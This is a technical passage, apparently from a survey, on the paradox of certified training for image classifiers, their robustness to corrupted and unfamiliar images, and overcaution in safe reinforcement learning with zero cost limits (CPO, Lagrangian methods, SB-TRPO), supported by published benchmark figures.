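*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) confirmed earlier reports that training on tighter bounds usually gives worse results than training on intervals, despite the damage that loose intervals do. Several methods get tighter bounds by keeping track of linear relations between neurons, so they would find that $x - x$ is 0. The table shows one of the paper's networks, trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset with a radius of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The tightness score, which is different from propagation tightness, reflects how much each method can certify on one fixed, ordinarily trained network.

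| Bound used in training | Tightness score | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Looseness can't be an advantage in itself. hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so it certifies everything that IBP does. Jovanović and colleagues prove that the best network for a strictly tighter bound has at least as high a certified accuracy as the best network for the looser one. A perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with hBox as with IBP. Real training adjusts the weights in small steps down the local slope of the loss, and it seems to get stuck before it reaches the best network.

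One explanation is *discontinuity*. Take the difference $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + w)$, which is always 0, where $w$ is a weight and $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$. While $w$ is between $-1$ and 1, the input to the ReLUs can have either sign, and hBox uses plain intervals, which give a lower bound of $-1 - w$. At $w = 1$ the input can no longer be negative, so hBox applies the exact relation and the bound jumps from nearly $-2$ to 0. But a training step to raise the bound from $w = 0.9$ follows the slope and lowers $w$, away from the jump. The IBP bound has no jump, because it reaches $-2$ at $w = 1$ and stays there as $w$ increases.

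Another explanation is *sensitivity*, meaning that small changes in the weights can alter the bound in complicated ways. DeepZ's bounds have no jumps, but they are ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth, which creates many places for training to get stuck. IBP bounds, by contrast, are piecewise linear in the first layer's weights. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) also discusses *non-smoothness*, or large swings in the loss along the training path.

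Balauca and colleagues tested these explanations by smoothing out jumps and shallow dips in the loss. They did this by replacing the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over small random changes to the weights. They also certified every network with the same powerful verifier, so differences in the results reflect the networks and not the bounds used to train them. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a small network. DeepPoly is mathematically the same bound as CROWN.

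| Radius | IBP, ordinary training | DeepPoly, ordinary training | IBP, smoothed | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

Once the loss was smooth, the tighter bound gave better results at both radii. At 2/255 it also outperformed ordinary IBP training, which is good evidence that the paradox there is a failure of optimisation. At 8/255, ordinary IBP training still clearly outperformed every other method. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii need stronger regularisation. Their smoothing method was only approximate and needed so much compute that they could do only short training runs, so the result at 8/255 doesn't settle whether looseness helps there.

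### Loosening the bound on purpose

Jovanović and colleagues also ran something close to the first half of the missing experiment, in which only the slack varies. They took IBP and widened each interval by $\omega$ at both ends before every ReLU. They also tried versions that widen the intervals less but introduce jumps. The table gives the average certified accuracy on MNIST over four training runs.

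| Version | $\omega = 0.01$ | $\omega = 1$ | $\omega = 1.5$ | $\omega = 3$ | $\omega = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jumps | 85.4% | 80.0% | 77.3% | 45.4% | 13.4% |
| Few jumps, tighter | 85.8% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 73.8% | 21.1% |
| Many jumps, tighter | 86.1% | 57.0% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 11.3% |

Without jumps, accuracy declined slowly at first and then collapsed, much as the delivery robot kept most of its reward until the slack crossed a threshold. About 11% of MNIST's test images show the digit 1, so networks that score exactly 11.3% in every run have probably learned a degenerate form of caution, answering "1" whatever the image shows.

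The columns also help to separate the effect of a looser bound from a failure of the optimiser. At $\omega = 1.5$, the version with many jumps had the tighter bound but collapsed completely, while the looser version without jumps still reached 77.3%. Looseness can't explain that collapse, so the optimiser must have failed. In the top row, which has no added jumps, only the slack changes. Even there, the fall doesn't come entirely from worse networks, because Jovanović and colleagues certified each network with the same loosened bound used to train it. Some of the networks at $\omega = 3$ may have been more robust than the bound could prove. They did not test the networks under distribution shift, which is the second half of the missing experiment.

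### Training on less than the full bound

The most successful methods use less IBP and combine it with adversarial training, which uses an attack to search for a harmful image within the radius and trains the network on that image. The usual attack, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss. An attack may miss the worst image, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas IBP minimises an upper bound.

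SABR, a method from 2023, first runs an attack to find a nearly worst-case image. It then draws a small box around that image, with radius $\lambda\epsilon$, and passes intervals through the network for this box alone. With $\lambda = 1$ the method is IBP, and with $\lambda = 0$ it is adversarial training. MTL-IBP, from 2024, computes both losses and mixes them:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

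Neither loss is a sound bound, because either can fall below the true worst case. This doesn't endanger the certificate, since a separate verifier checks the finished network with sound methods. If training understates the danger, the verifier certifies fewer images, but it never certifies an image wrongly. (A safety filter has no such second check, so an unsound bound there could let a dangerous action through.)

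Mao and colleagues found that at a perturbation radius of 2/255, propagation tightness was 0.182 with SABR, compared with 0.803 with IBP. Natural accuracy was 75.6% with SABR and 63.0% with IBP, and certified accuracy was 57.7% and 51.3%. IBP had made the intervals much tighter than the proofs needed. At 8/255, SABR needed a tightness of 0.950, and its certified accuracy was only 0.2 points higher than IBP's.

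### How much of the lost accuracy is avoidable

Comparisons between published methods are unreliable when research groups use different training schedules and verifiers. Mao, Balauca and Vechev therefore retrained the main methods in one software library, using the same seven-layer architecture and searching systematically for good settings. They also fixed errors in how earlier code handled a standard normalisation step. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, where standard training reaches 91.27% natural accuracy. "Attacked" is the share of images the network still classifies correctly under strong attacks, so true robustness lies between the certified and attacked figures.

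| Radius | Training method | Natural | Certified | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 78.71% | about 0% | 35.93% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% | 35.34% | 36.11% |
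| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |

At 2/255, much of IBP's caution was avoidable. IBP lost 23.8 points of natural accuracy relative to standard training, and MTL-IBP recovered 11.3 of them while also certifying 8.4 points more of the images. Choosing IBP over MTL-IBP here is like the delivery robot rejecting an option that is both safer and more rewarding.

At 8/255, MTL-IBP recovered 5.8 points of natural accuracy, but its certified accuracy was only 0.13 points higher. Some of the lost accuracy was still avoidable, because the network could classify more images correctly without losing any certificates. The other 37 points are harder to interpret, because no method in this comparison recovered them while keeping its certificates, but that doesn't prove that no method could.

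A larger radius is also a stricter requirement, which by itself lowers accuracy. Adversarial training gives a rough estimate of this effect because it uses the same radius without an upper bound. Its natural accuracy was 2.6 points below standard training at 2/255 and 12.6 points below at 8/255, while IBP's was 23.8 and 42.8 points below. Most of IBP's drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from making the network provable with intervals, and a smaller part from the radius. The estimate is rough because nobody knows how robust the adversarially trained networks are. The verifier spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images and certified none of them.

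The attack results also raise doubts about whether IBP's caution reduces true risk at the smaller radius. Its network withstood attacks on 56.10% of images, compared with 72.41% for adversarial training, mainly because it misclassified so many images even without an attack. IBP's certified and attacked figures are almost the same, so the network's robustness is known almost exactly. That may be valuable to someone who needs a guarantee, but it doesn't make the network harder to fool.

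### Inactive neurons

IBP training tends to switch neurons off. A ReLU whose input is always negative outputs 0, so its interval has no width and doesn't loosen the bounds. This looks like a small-scale version of freezing, and earlier researchers thought it wasted the network's capacity.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev measured the share of neurons that are active on unaltered images and found a more complicated pattern. On MNIST with a radius of 0.1, MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP, yet had higher natural and certified accuracy. With a radius of 0.3, it kept more neurons active than IBP and again did better on both measures. Inactive neurons are therefore not a reliable sign of overcaution. The better methods seem to keep the neurons needed for the task, much as the racing certificate with the most slack was still precise in the states that mattered. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius,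 however, none of the certified methods kept more neurons active, while adversarial training did.

Propagation tightness followed a similar pattern. At small radii, the methods with the lowest tightness consistently had the highest certified accuracy. At large radii the relationship was much weaker, and methods with similar tightness could differ considerably. Reducing the regularisation is therefore a reliable improvement only when the radius is small. (These results all concern images like those in training; the same networks had mixed results on corrupted images.)

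### Better tuning

Even the settings used in CTBench were not the best ones. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that comparing one network per method can mislead, because every method can trade natural accuracy for certified accuracy. They ran 300 automated trials per method on each benchmark to find its *Pareto front*, the set of networks for which improving one kind of accuracy means lowering the other. The results showed that earlier comparisons had undertuned nearly every method.

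CROWN-IBP gave the most surprising result on CIFAR-10. It computes its final bounds with the tighter CROWN method and can shift gradually to plain intervals during training. At 2/255, CTBench had reported 67.60% natural and 57.11% certified accuracy for it. Better settings raised these to 76.33% and 60.94%, well above tuned IBP's 69.18% and 55.99%. The best settings at this radius kept substantial weight on the tighter bounds until the end of training, while those at 8/255 ended almost entirely on plain intervals. The paradox of certified training therefore holds less widely than it once seemed to, and it is strongest at large radii, which is consistent with the smoothing results.

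Tuning closed most of IBP's gap in natural accuracy with MTL-IBP at 8/255, but not at 2/255. At 2/255, MTL-IBP reached 79.87% natural and 64.54% certified accuracy, so its lead over IBP stayed at about 11 and 9 points. At 8/255, one tuned IBP network reached 52.59% and 35.09%, compared with 54.18% and 35.27% for MTL-IBP. The gap in natural accuracy there shrank from 5.8 points to 1.6, which suggests that poor settings had caused most of it. But IBP's best settings also gave more weight to the ordinary loss on unaltered images, so tuning had made IBP less pessimistic.

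All these accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's common practice of choosing settings on the test images. When they chose settings on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. Even tests on familiar kinds of images have therefore overstated how well certified networks generalise, though the effect on absolute performance is clearer than the effect on the ranking of methods.

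### Learning from a less cautious teacher

Two methods from 2026 try to recover more accuracy through *distillation*, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both, the teacher is adversarially trained, which makes it accurate and hard to attack but almost impossible to certify. The student also trains on IBP bounds so that its robustness can still be certified.

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains the student to match the teacher's internal features, the values just before the final layer. Adding this to CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP, raised natural accuracy at 2/255 from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, natural accuracy rose from 54.13% to 55.18%, with no clear change in certified accuracy. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis,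 Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) instead train the student to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on the originals. Their method, AD-CERT, reached 79.21% natural and 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255.

Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with De Palma's method at 2/255, using the same teacher and verifier. AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 5.4 points higher, and its natural accuracy was 1.8 points lower. However, they used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and the certified accuracy De Palma reported was much closer to AD-CERT's. Results from both methods show that even the best earlier networks had some avoidable caution at 2/255. At 8/255, AD-CERT's student was still about 20 points below its teacher in natural accuracy, and De Palma's student was about 23 points below its teacher.

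Melis and colleagues also list results for SortNet, a network without ReLUs whose architecture limits how far its outputs can move when the input changes. At 8/255, it reaches 54.84% natural accuracy and 40.39% certified accuracy, above the plateau near 35%. At least part of the caution at that radius therefore comes from combining ReLU networks with interval-based training rather than from the task itself. At 2/255, SortNet certifies 56.94% of images, about 8 points fewer than AD-CERT.

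## Certified classifiers on corrupted and unfamiliar images

A certificate for an image covers only the small box of images around it. Fog, blur or a change of lighting takes a photograph far outside that box, so any help from certified training there depends on how the network generalises. Certified training makes a network less sensitive to changes in the image, but also considerably less accurate. The lower sensitivity might extend to changes that were not in its training, or it might be limited to changes inside the box, in which case the network's caution would not carry over to corrupted images.

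### Corrupted digits and photographs

Mao and colleagues tested this with the networks from their CTBench benchmark. They used MNIST-C, a copy of the MNIST test digits with 15 kinds of corruption that leave the digits readable. They compared standard training with adversarial and certified training at radii of 0.1 and 0.3, and no network had seen the corruptions before. Their score for each corruption was

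$$G = \frac{\text{accuracy on corrupted images}}{\text{natural accuracy}}.$$

Certified training scored higher than standard training on many corruptions, sometimes by a wide margin. Certified and adversarial training both failed on changes in brightness. Certified networks did better than adversarially trained ones on images reduced to the outlines of the digits, but worse on images with a stripe across them. Mao and colleagues report that certified training tends to either help greatly or hurt significantly, depending on the corruption.

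Mao and colleagues found much the same on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted photographs. Both kinds of robust training helped against local damage such as blur, noise and pixelation, but coped worse than standard training with changes to the whole image, such as brightness and contrast. They suggest that robust training mainly steadies a network close to its training images, and that global changes move an image too far away. Some arithmetic supports this, since a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and raising all of them by 0.1 moves the image as far, in straight-line distance, as switching about 31 of them from 0 to 1. But the explanation is still an untested intuition, and blur and noise usually take an image outside the certified box too, because even one pixel changing by more than the radius does so.

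Loose bounds can't fully explain the failure on brightness, because adversarial training uses no upper bound and also failed. The radius seems to matter little, since raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 changed the scores significantly in only a few cases. The methods with the highest certified accuracy did not reliably do best on corrupted images, so an engineer who picks a network for its certificates may not get the one that performs best in fog or with a dirty lens.

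### How a ratio can flatter a cautious network

The score $G$ measures how much of its accuracy a network keeps, so a network that starts with low accuracy can still score well. The table below uses CTBench's natural accuracies for CIFAR-10, with IBP at a radius of 8/255, and invented results for one corruption.

| Network | Natural accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
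| Standard training | 91.27% | 63.9% | 0.70 |
| IBP training | 48.51% | 46.1% | 0.95 |
| Same answer for every image | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |

The IBP network has the better ratio but misclassifies many more of the corrupted images. The network that always gives the same answer has a perfect ratio, although its caution is completely degenerate. Even if corruption did not lower the IBP network's accuracy at all, the standard network would classify more corrupted images correctly unless its own ratio fell below 0.53.

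This hardly affects the MNIST results. At a radius of 0.3, IBP's natural accuracy on MNIST is 98.54%, compared with 99.50% for standard training, so a clearly higher ratio means more correct answers. On CIFAR-10, the gains may come partly or wholly from the low starting accuracy. There is therefore good evidence that certified training helps with corrupted images of handwritten digits, but much weaker evidence that it helps with corrupted photographs.

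### Variation between training runs

The corruption tests also call for care because they seem to rest on one network per method. Networks can differ a lot even when only the random seed changes, which is the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten to spot frost in a NASA dataset of Mars photographs. They ran a verifier on 100 test images for each network. The MNIST networks had almost identical accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But at a radius of 0.007, the share of images the verifier could certify averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On the Mars images, the largest standard deviation of that share was 11.8 points.

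Le and Cao warn that this spread is larger than most of the improvements reported in papers on certified robustness. However, they used ordinary training, which does not optimise for provable robustness and so leaves it largely to chance. Results vary much less with certified training. When Mao and colleagues trained each certified method with three seeds, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was below 0.7 points on every benchmark. But neither kind of training optimises for robustness to fog or brightness, so behaviour on corrupted images could still vary widely between seeds.

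Le and Cao also tested whether the training seeds that did best on some images did best on others. They split the 100 images into two halves and compared how many images in each half the verifier could certify for each network. On MNIST the correlation between the halves was at least 96.6%. On the Mars images it ranged from 31.1% to 83.4%, depending on the radius. With only ten networks, a correlation below about 63% isn't statistically significant at the 5% level, and four of the six Mars results fall below that. Both halves came from the same dataset, so this wasn't a test of distribution shift. Even without a shift, a network that looks unusually robust on 50 frost images may be ordinary on another 50.

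### Drift towards a constant answer

Corrupted images still show something the network knows. For images further from the training data, a common worry is that networks become confidently wrong, and there is a proof that ReLU networks are overconfident far enough away. That proof concerns inputs that grow without limit, however, and real images have a limited range of brightness. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more orderly pattern. As images become less familiar, a network's outputs often drift towards one constant answer, close to the best answer it could give without looking at the image:

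$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i).$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the correct answers in the training data and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. For an ordinary classifier, $f^{*}$ is the frequency of each class in training. If a tenth of the training images are cats, the network's probability for "cat" drifts towards 10%.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions. The shifts included added noise, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new data from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs usually came to $f^{*}$.

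Each layer of a network multiplies its input by weights and adds constants called biases. The weights respond strongly to the few patterns that mattered in training. Unfamiliar images match these patterns poorly, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until mostly the biases remain, and these produce an output close to $f^{*}$. Kang and colleagues measured both effects in trained networks and proved related results for a simplified type of ReLU network.

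Drift leads to caution only if the constant answer is a cautious one. In one experiment, an agent earned 1 point for naming the right class of a CIFAR-10 image, lost 4 for naming a wrong one, and got 0 for abstaining. The network learned to predict the reward of each option, and the agent took the option with the highest prediction. For an agent that can't see the image, naming any of the ten classes is worth

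$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5,$$

so the best constant policy is to abstain. On a clear image the prediction for the right class is close to 1. As noise increases, it drifts towards $-3.5$, and once it has gone 22% of the way it falls below 0 and the agent abstains.

On four datasets, the reward-predicting agent abstained more often on less familiar images. An ordinary classifier never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the agent's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. Its caution was useful, and it came from predicting rewards, without any safety bound.

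The same drift can be dangerous when the constant answer is risky. If 95% of the scans in a medical training set are healthy, an ordinary classifier will drift towards "healthy" on scans from an unfamiliar machine and could miss disease. A delivery robot that drifts towards waiting will also wait in the path of vans, where it could be hit.

The pattern has exceptions. Adversarial images moved an MNIST classifier's outputs away from the constant answer, perhaps because the attack selects changes that match the network's weights. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted as expected when the images were blurred, but gave higher ages when they were covered in random specks. Kang and colleagues suspect that it treated the specks as wrinkles. They can't fully explain when drift occurs, and they left multi-step tasks to future work.

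Nobody seems to have tested for drift in certified networks. Certified training removes many of the adversarial images that break the pattern, which might make drift more reliable. But it also changes the weights and switches off neurons, and the explanation for drift depends on both.

### Interval bounds that enforce low confidence

A designer can also train a network directly for caution on unfamiliar images. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) did this with interval bounds. They trained networks to classify familiar images as usual while lowering an upper bound on the network's confidence over a whole box around each unfamiliar image. The unfamiliar images came from a collection of 50 million.

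The caution carried over to images of a new kind. A digit classifier that had never seen letters had an average confidence of 98.4% on digits and 27.1% on letters, compared with 91.5% on letters after ordinary training. Its accuracy on digits fell by only 0.7 points. The guarantee carried over much less well. A randomly chosen digit got higher confidence than a randomly chosen letter 99.0% of the time, but when an attacker could alter the letter within a radius of 0.3, this fell to at most 53.8%, little better than chance, and the proven minimum was 3.3%.

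On CIFAR-10, applying the bound to every unfamiliar image made the classifier overcautious. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured how often the classifier was more confident on a CIFAR-10 image than on an image from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes.

| Training on unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10 image gets higher confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| Low confidence on the image itself | 92.9% |
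| Low bound over the box, for the easiest 80% of images | 85.6% |
| Low bound over the box, for all images | 70.0% |

Accuracy stayed near 90% throughout, but when the bound was applied to all images, confidence became a worse guide than without such training. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to the "unfamiliar" collection, which still contained pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. The network could satisfy the bound on those pictures only by losing confidence in familiar images too. The main cause seems to be a requirement too strict for the data. Loose intervals may have added to the problem, but the experiment didn't vary them separately. A follow-up, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), reports similar guarantees with almost no loss in accuracy or in the ability to spot unaltered unfamiliar images. The method also guarantees that confidence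 falls as inputs move away from the training data.

### What a certificate covers on a shifted image

A verifier can check a foggy photograph just as it checks a clear one. This is especially easy for networks whose design limits how fast their outputs can change. If the gap between the two highest scores can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then a gap of $m$ guarantees the same answer within a distance of $m/L$. With $m = 0.6$ and $L = 2$, the distance is 0.3. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that a known limit of this kind gives a certificate for any input with a single run of the network.

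Such a certificate guarantees that small further changes to the image won't alter the network's answer, but not that the answer is right. If fog makes the network classify a lorry as a ship, the certificate may prove that it will still label it a ship after any small change. Certified accuracy does count correct answers, but only on the test images that the researchers labelled and checked, so a figure of 64% on clear photographs doesn't measure accuracy on foggy ones.

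Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured how certificates hold up on corrupted images. They studied *randomized smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two most common answers have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the answer is stable within a radius of

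$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a vote of 90% to 10% gives a radius of 0.32, and a vote of 60% to 40% gives 0.06.

Sun and colleagues averaged this radius over all test images, counting it as zero whenever the answer was wrong. On CIFAR-10, the average fell from 0.461 on clean images to 0.435 with fine-grained corruptions such as noise, but to 0.301 with fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast. On the larger ImageNet images, this second group reduced it from 0.600 to 0.155. These networks were trained on random noise rather than interval bounds, but they too did worst on changes that affect the whole image. Training on more varied alterations raised the 0.301 to 0.384 and the 0.155 to 0.239, so a narrow range of training images accounts for at least part of the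 loss.

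## Simulated robots trained with zero allowed violations

A computer can calculate a sound bound on an image classifier's worst case. Designers usually don't calculate one for robots that learn by trial and error in a simulator, and instead count how often the robot does something unsafe. These robots can still become badly overcautious, especially when designers allow no violations. Several standard algorithms then produce robots that avoid their task and still break the safety rule in some episodes.

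### Tasks, rewards and costs

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard suite of tasks, which extends OpenAI's earlier Safety Gym. The simplest robots are Point, which can turn and drive forwards or backwards, and Car, which has two driven wheels. Others have legs or swim.

| Task | The robot earns reward for | The robot incurs cost for |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Getting closer to a marked spot, with a bonus for reaching it | Entering hazard zones or touching fragile vases |
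| Push | Moving a box to a marked spot | Entering hazard zones or hitting pillars |
| Circle | Running along a circle | Crossing walls that cut off parts of the circle |
| Velocity | Moving forward quickly | Exceeding a speed limit |

A violation typically adds 1 to the cost at each time step, so the usual limit of 25 allows a robot to spend an average of 25 steps per episode in hazard zones. The simulator reports every cost exactly, so the measurement adds no slack.

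In Goal tasks, a robot that stands still earns zero reward. It also commits no violations, because the hazards and vases don't move. A robot with a negative reward has therefore done worse than one that stands still.

### Penalties that adjust during training

The simplest way to train a robot to avoid violations is to subtract a fixed penalty from its reward for each one, but the right penalty is hard to find. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this with a four-legged robot on a Circle task. With a penalty of 1, the robot committed a huge number of violations. With a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

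*Lagrangian methods* adjust the penalty during training. After each round of practice, they compare the policy's average cost $J_C(\pi_k)$ with the limit $d$ and update the penalty, or *multiplier*, $\nu$:

$$\nu_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \nu_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big).$$

The policy then learns from its reward minus $\nu$ times its cost. With a limit of 25 and a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.01, an average cost of 45 raises the multiplier $\nu$ by 0.2, and an average cost of 5 lowers it by 0.2.

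The multiplier can adjust too slowly. In one of Achiam and colleagues' runs, the four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates. Its costs then rose sharply, before the multiplier could catch up. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept the Point robot within its limit but substantially reduced its reward. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) note in *GUARD* that TRPO-Lagrangian, one of the most common versions, has no theoretical guarantee of meeting the limit.

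### Constrained policy optimization, step by step

CPO was an attempt to keep the policy close to the limit throughout training. It first runs the current policy $\pi_k$ and estimates the *advantage* of each action, which is how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average choice in the same state. It estimates a cost advantage in the same way. It then looks for a new policy that solves

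$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The first constraint keeps the predicted cost of the new policy under the limit. The second limits how much the action probabilities can change in one update, and the policies it allows form the *trust region*. The predictions assume the new policy visits the same states as the old one, so they are reliable only for small changes.

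Neural networks have too many parameters for this problem to be solved exactly, so CPO uses linear approximations of the reward and cost. It then shrinks the proposed step until the constraints hold on the sampled data. If no policy in the trust region seems to meet the limit, CPO switches to its recovery updates.

### A guarantee too loose to use

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how unsafe one exact update can be:

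$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state. Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, the step size $\delta$ is 0.01 and $\epsilon_C$ is 1. The extra term is then

$$\frac{0.141 \times 0.99}{0.0001} \approx 1{,}400.$$

But a robot that incurs a cost of at most 1 per step can't exceed a discounted total of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so the bound is sound but vacuous, like a bound of 1 on a probability. If $\epsilon_C$ stayed at 1, the step size would have to be about five billionths to reduce the extra term to 1.

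Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that keeps a proved upper bound on the cost under the limit. With the same figures, if a policy's cost is 5 below its limit and the advantages predict no change in cost, this update allows the policy to change by only about 0.00000013 on the scale of $\delta$, roughly 78,000 times less than 0.01. A robot trained this way would be overcautious in the unusual sense that training would barely change its behaviour. Achiam and colleagues recognised that the steps would be too small in practice, so CPO uses the trust region instead. The looseness of the proved bound therefore can't make a CPO-trained robot overcautious.

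Achiam and colleagues used a different upper bound in most of their own experiments. To allow for CPO's approximation errors, they added to the cost of each step a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon afterwards. This estimate is never negative, so the inflated cost is always at least as high as the true one. Training on the inflated cost generally kept the true cost closer to the limit and made up for almost all of CPO's errors. The added cost probably helped because it was concentrated near danger and rose before a violation happened. They did not test whether this caution carried over to new conditions.

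### Why a zero limit stalls learning

With a limit of zero, a Lagrangian multiplier can never fall, because $J_C(\pi_k) - 0$ is never negative. Suppose a robot's cost averages 10 for its first 100 updates. With a learning rate of 0.01, the multiplier rises from 0 to 10. If the cost then drops to 1 for another 100 updates, the multiplier still rises to 11. With the same costs and a limit of 25, the multiplier would have stayed at 0.

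A large multiplier can make the robot overcautious because the robot learns in small steps, through policies that still make mistakes, and the penalty makes these policies score worse than staying away from the task. A perfect optimiser would avoid this problem by finding the best policy with no violations, which incurs no penalty and so keeps its full score however large the multiplier. Wagner and colleagues note that performance depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value, because the robot is unsafe if that value is too low and stays overcautious if it is too high.

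CPO gets stuck in the same way as in Wagner and colleagues' two-state example, because its recovery updates ignore reward. An untrained robot will probably run into something, and CPO then changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

Here $b$ is the direction in which cost rises fastest, and $H$ measures how strongly each change in the parameters alters the policy. A robot trained this way often moves to a corner without hazards because that is easiest. To leave, it would have to risk violations for a while, which CPO doesn't allow.

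In Goal and Push tasks, the costs also give the robot little feedback on how to pass a hazard safely, because a narrow miss incurs the same zero cost as staying far away.

### Asking for less than the largest cost reduction

Wagner and colleagues designed SB-TRPO, their safety-biased method, to avoid this trap. Each update mixes two steps, one that would reduce cost as much as possible within the trust region and another that would raise reward as much as possible. The mix uses just enough of the cost step to achieve a fraction $\beta$ of the largest possible cost reduction. They call $\beta$ the *safety bias* and set it to 0.75.

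For example, suppose the cost step would reduce cost by 4, and the reward step would raise it by 1. SB-TRPO then needs a reduction of $0.75 \times 4 = 3$. A mix of 80% cost step and 20% reward step gives

$$0.8 \times (-4) + 0.2 \times 1 = -3.$$

The mix would contain only the cost step if $\beta$ were 1, as in CPO's recovery, but a $\beta$ below 1 lets the robot keep learning its task while it is still making mistakes.

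### Results with a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten existing algorithms on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, using the hardest level of each navigation task. They set the cost limit of every existing algorithm to zero and trained each one five times, for 20 million steps per run. Their two main measures were *safety probability*, the share of episodes without a violation, and *safe reward*, the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero. If a robot's safe episodes have negative rewards, counting its unsafe episodes as zero raises its average. Both measures came from the last 50 training episodes, so the results, unlike tests of similar algorithms on unseen simulated patients, don't show how the caution carries over to new conditions.

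The table gives safe reward first and safety probability second. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO whose trust region includes a barrier that penalises steps more heavily as they approach the limit.

| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.54 / 0.97 | 11 / 0.81 | 7.5 / 0.99 |
| Point Push | −1.2 / 0.77 | −1.4 / 0.83 | −0.49 / 0.78 | 0.33 / 0.79 |
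| Car Push | −1.3 / 0.93 | −1.2 / 0.88 | −0.19 / 0.89 | 0.38 / 0.71 |
| Point Goal | −1.3 / 0.86 | −2.2 / 0.88 | 0.09 / 0.79 | 1.6 / 0.68 |
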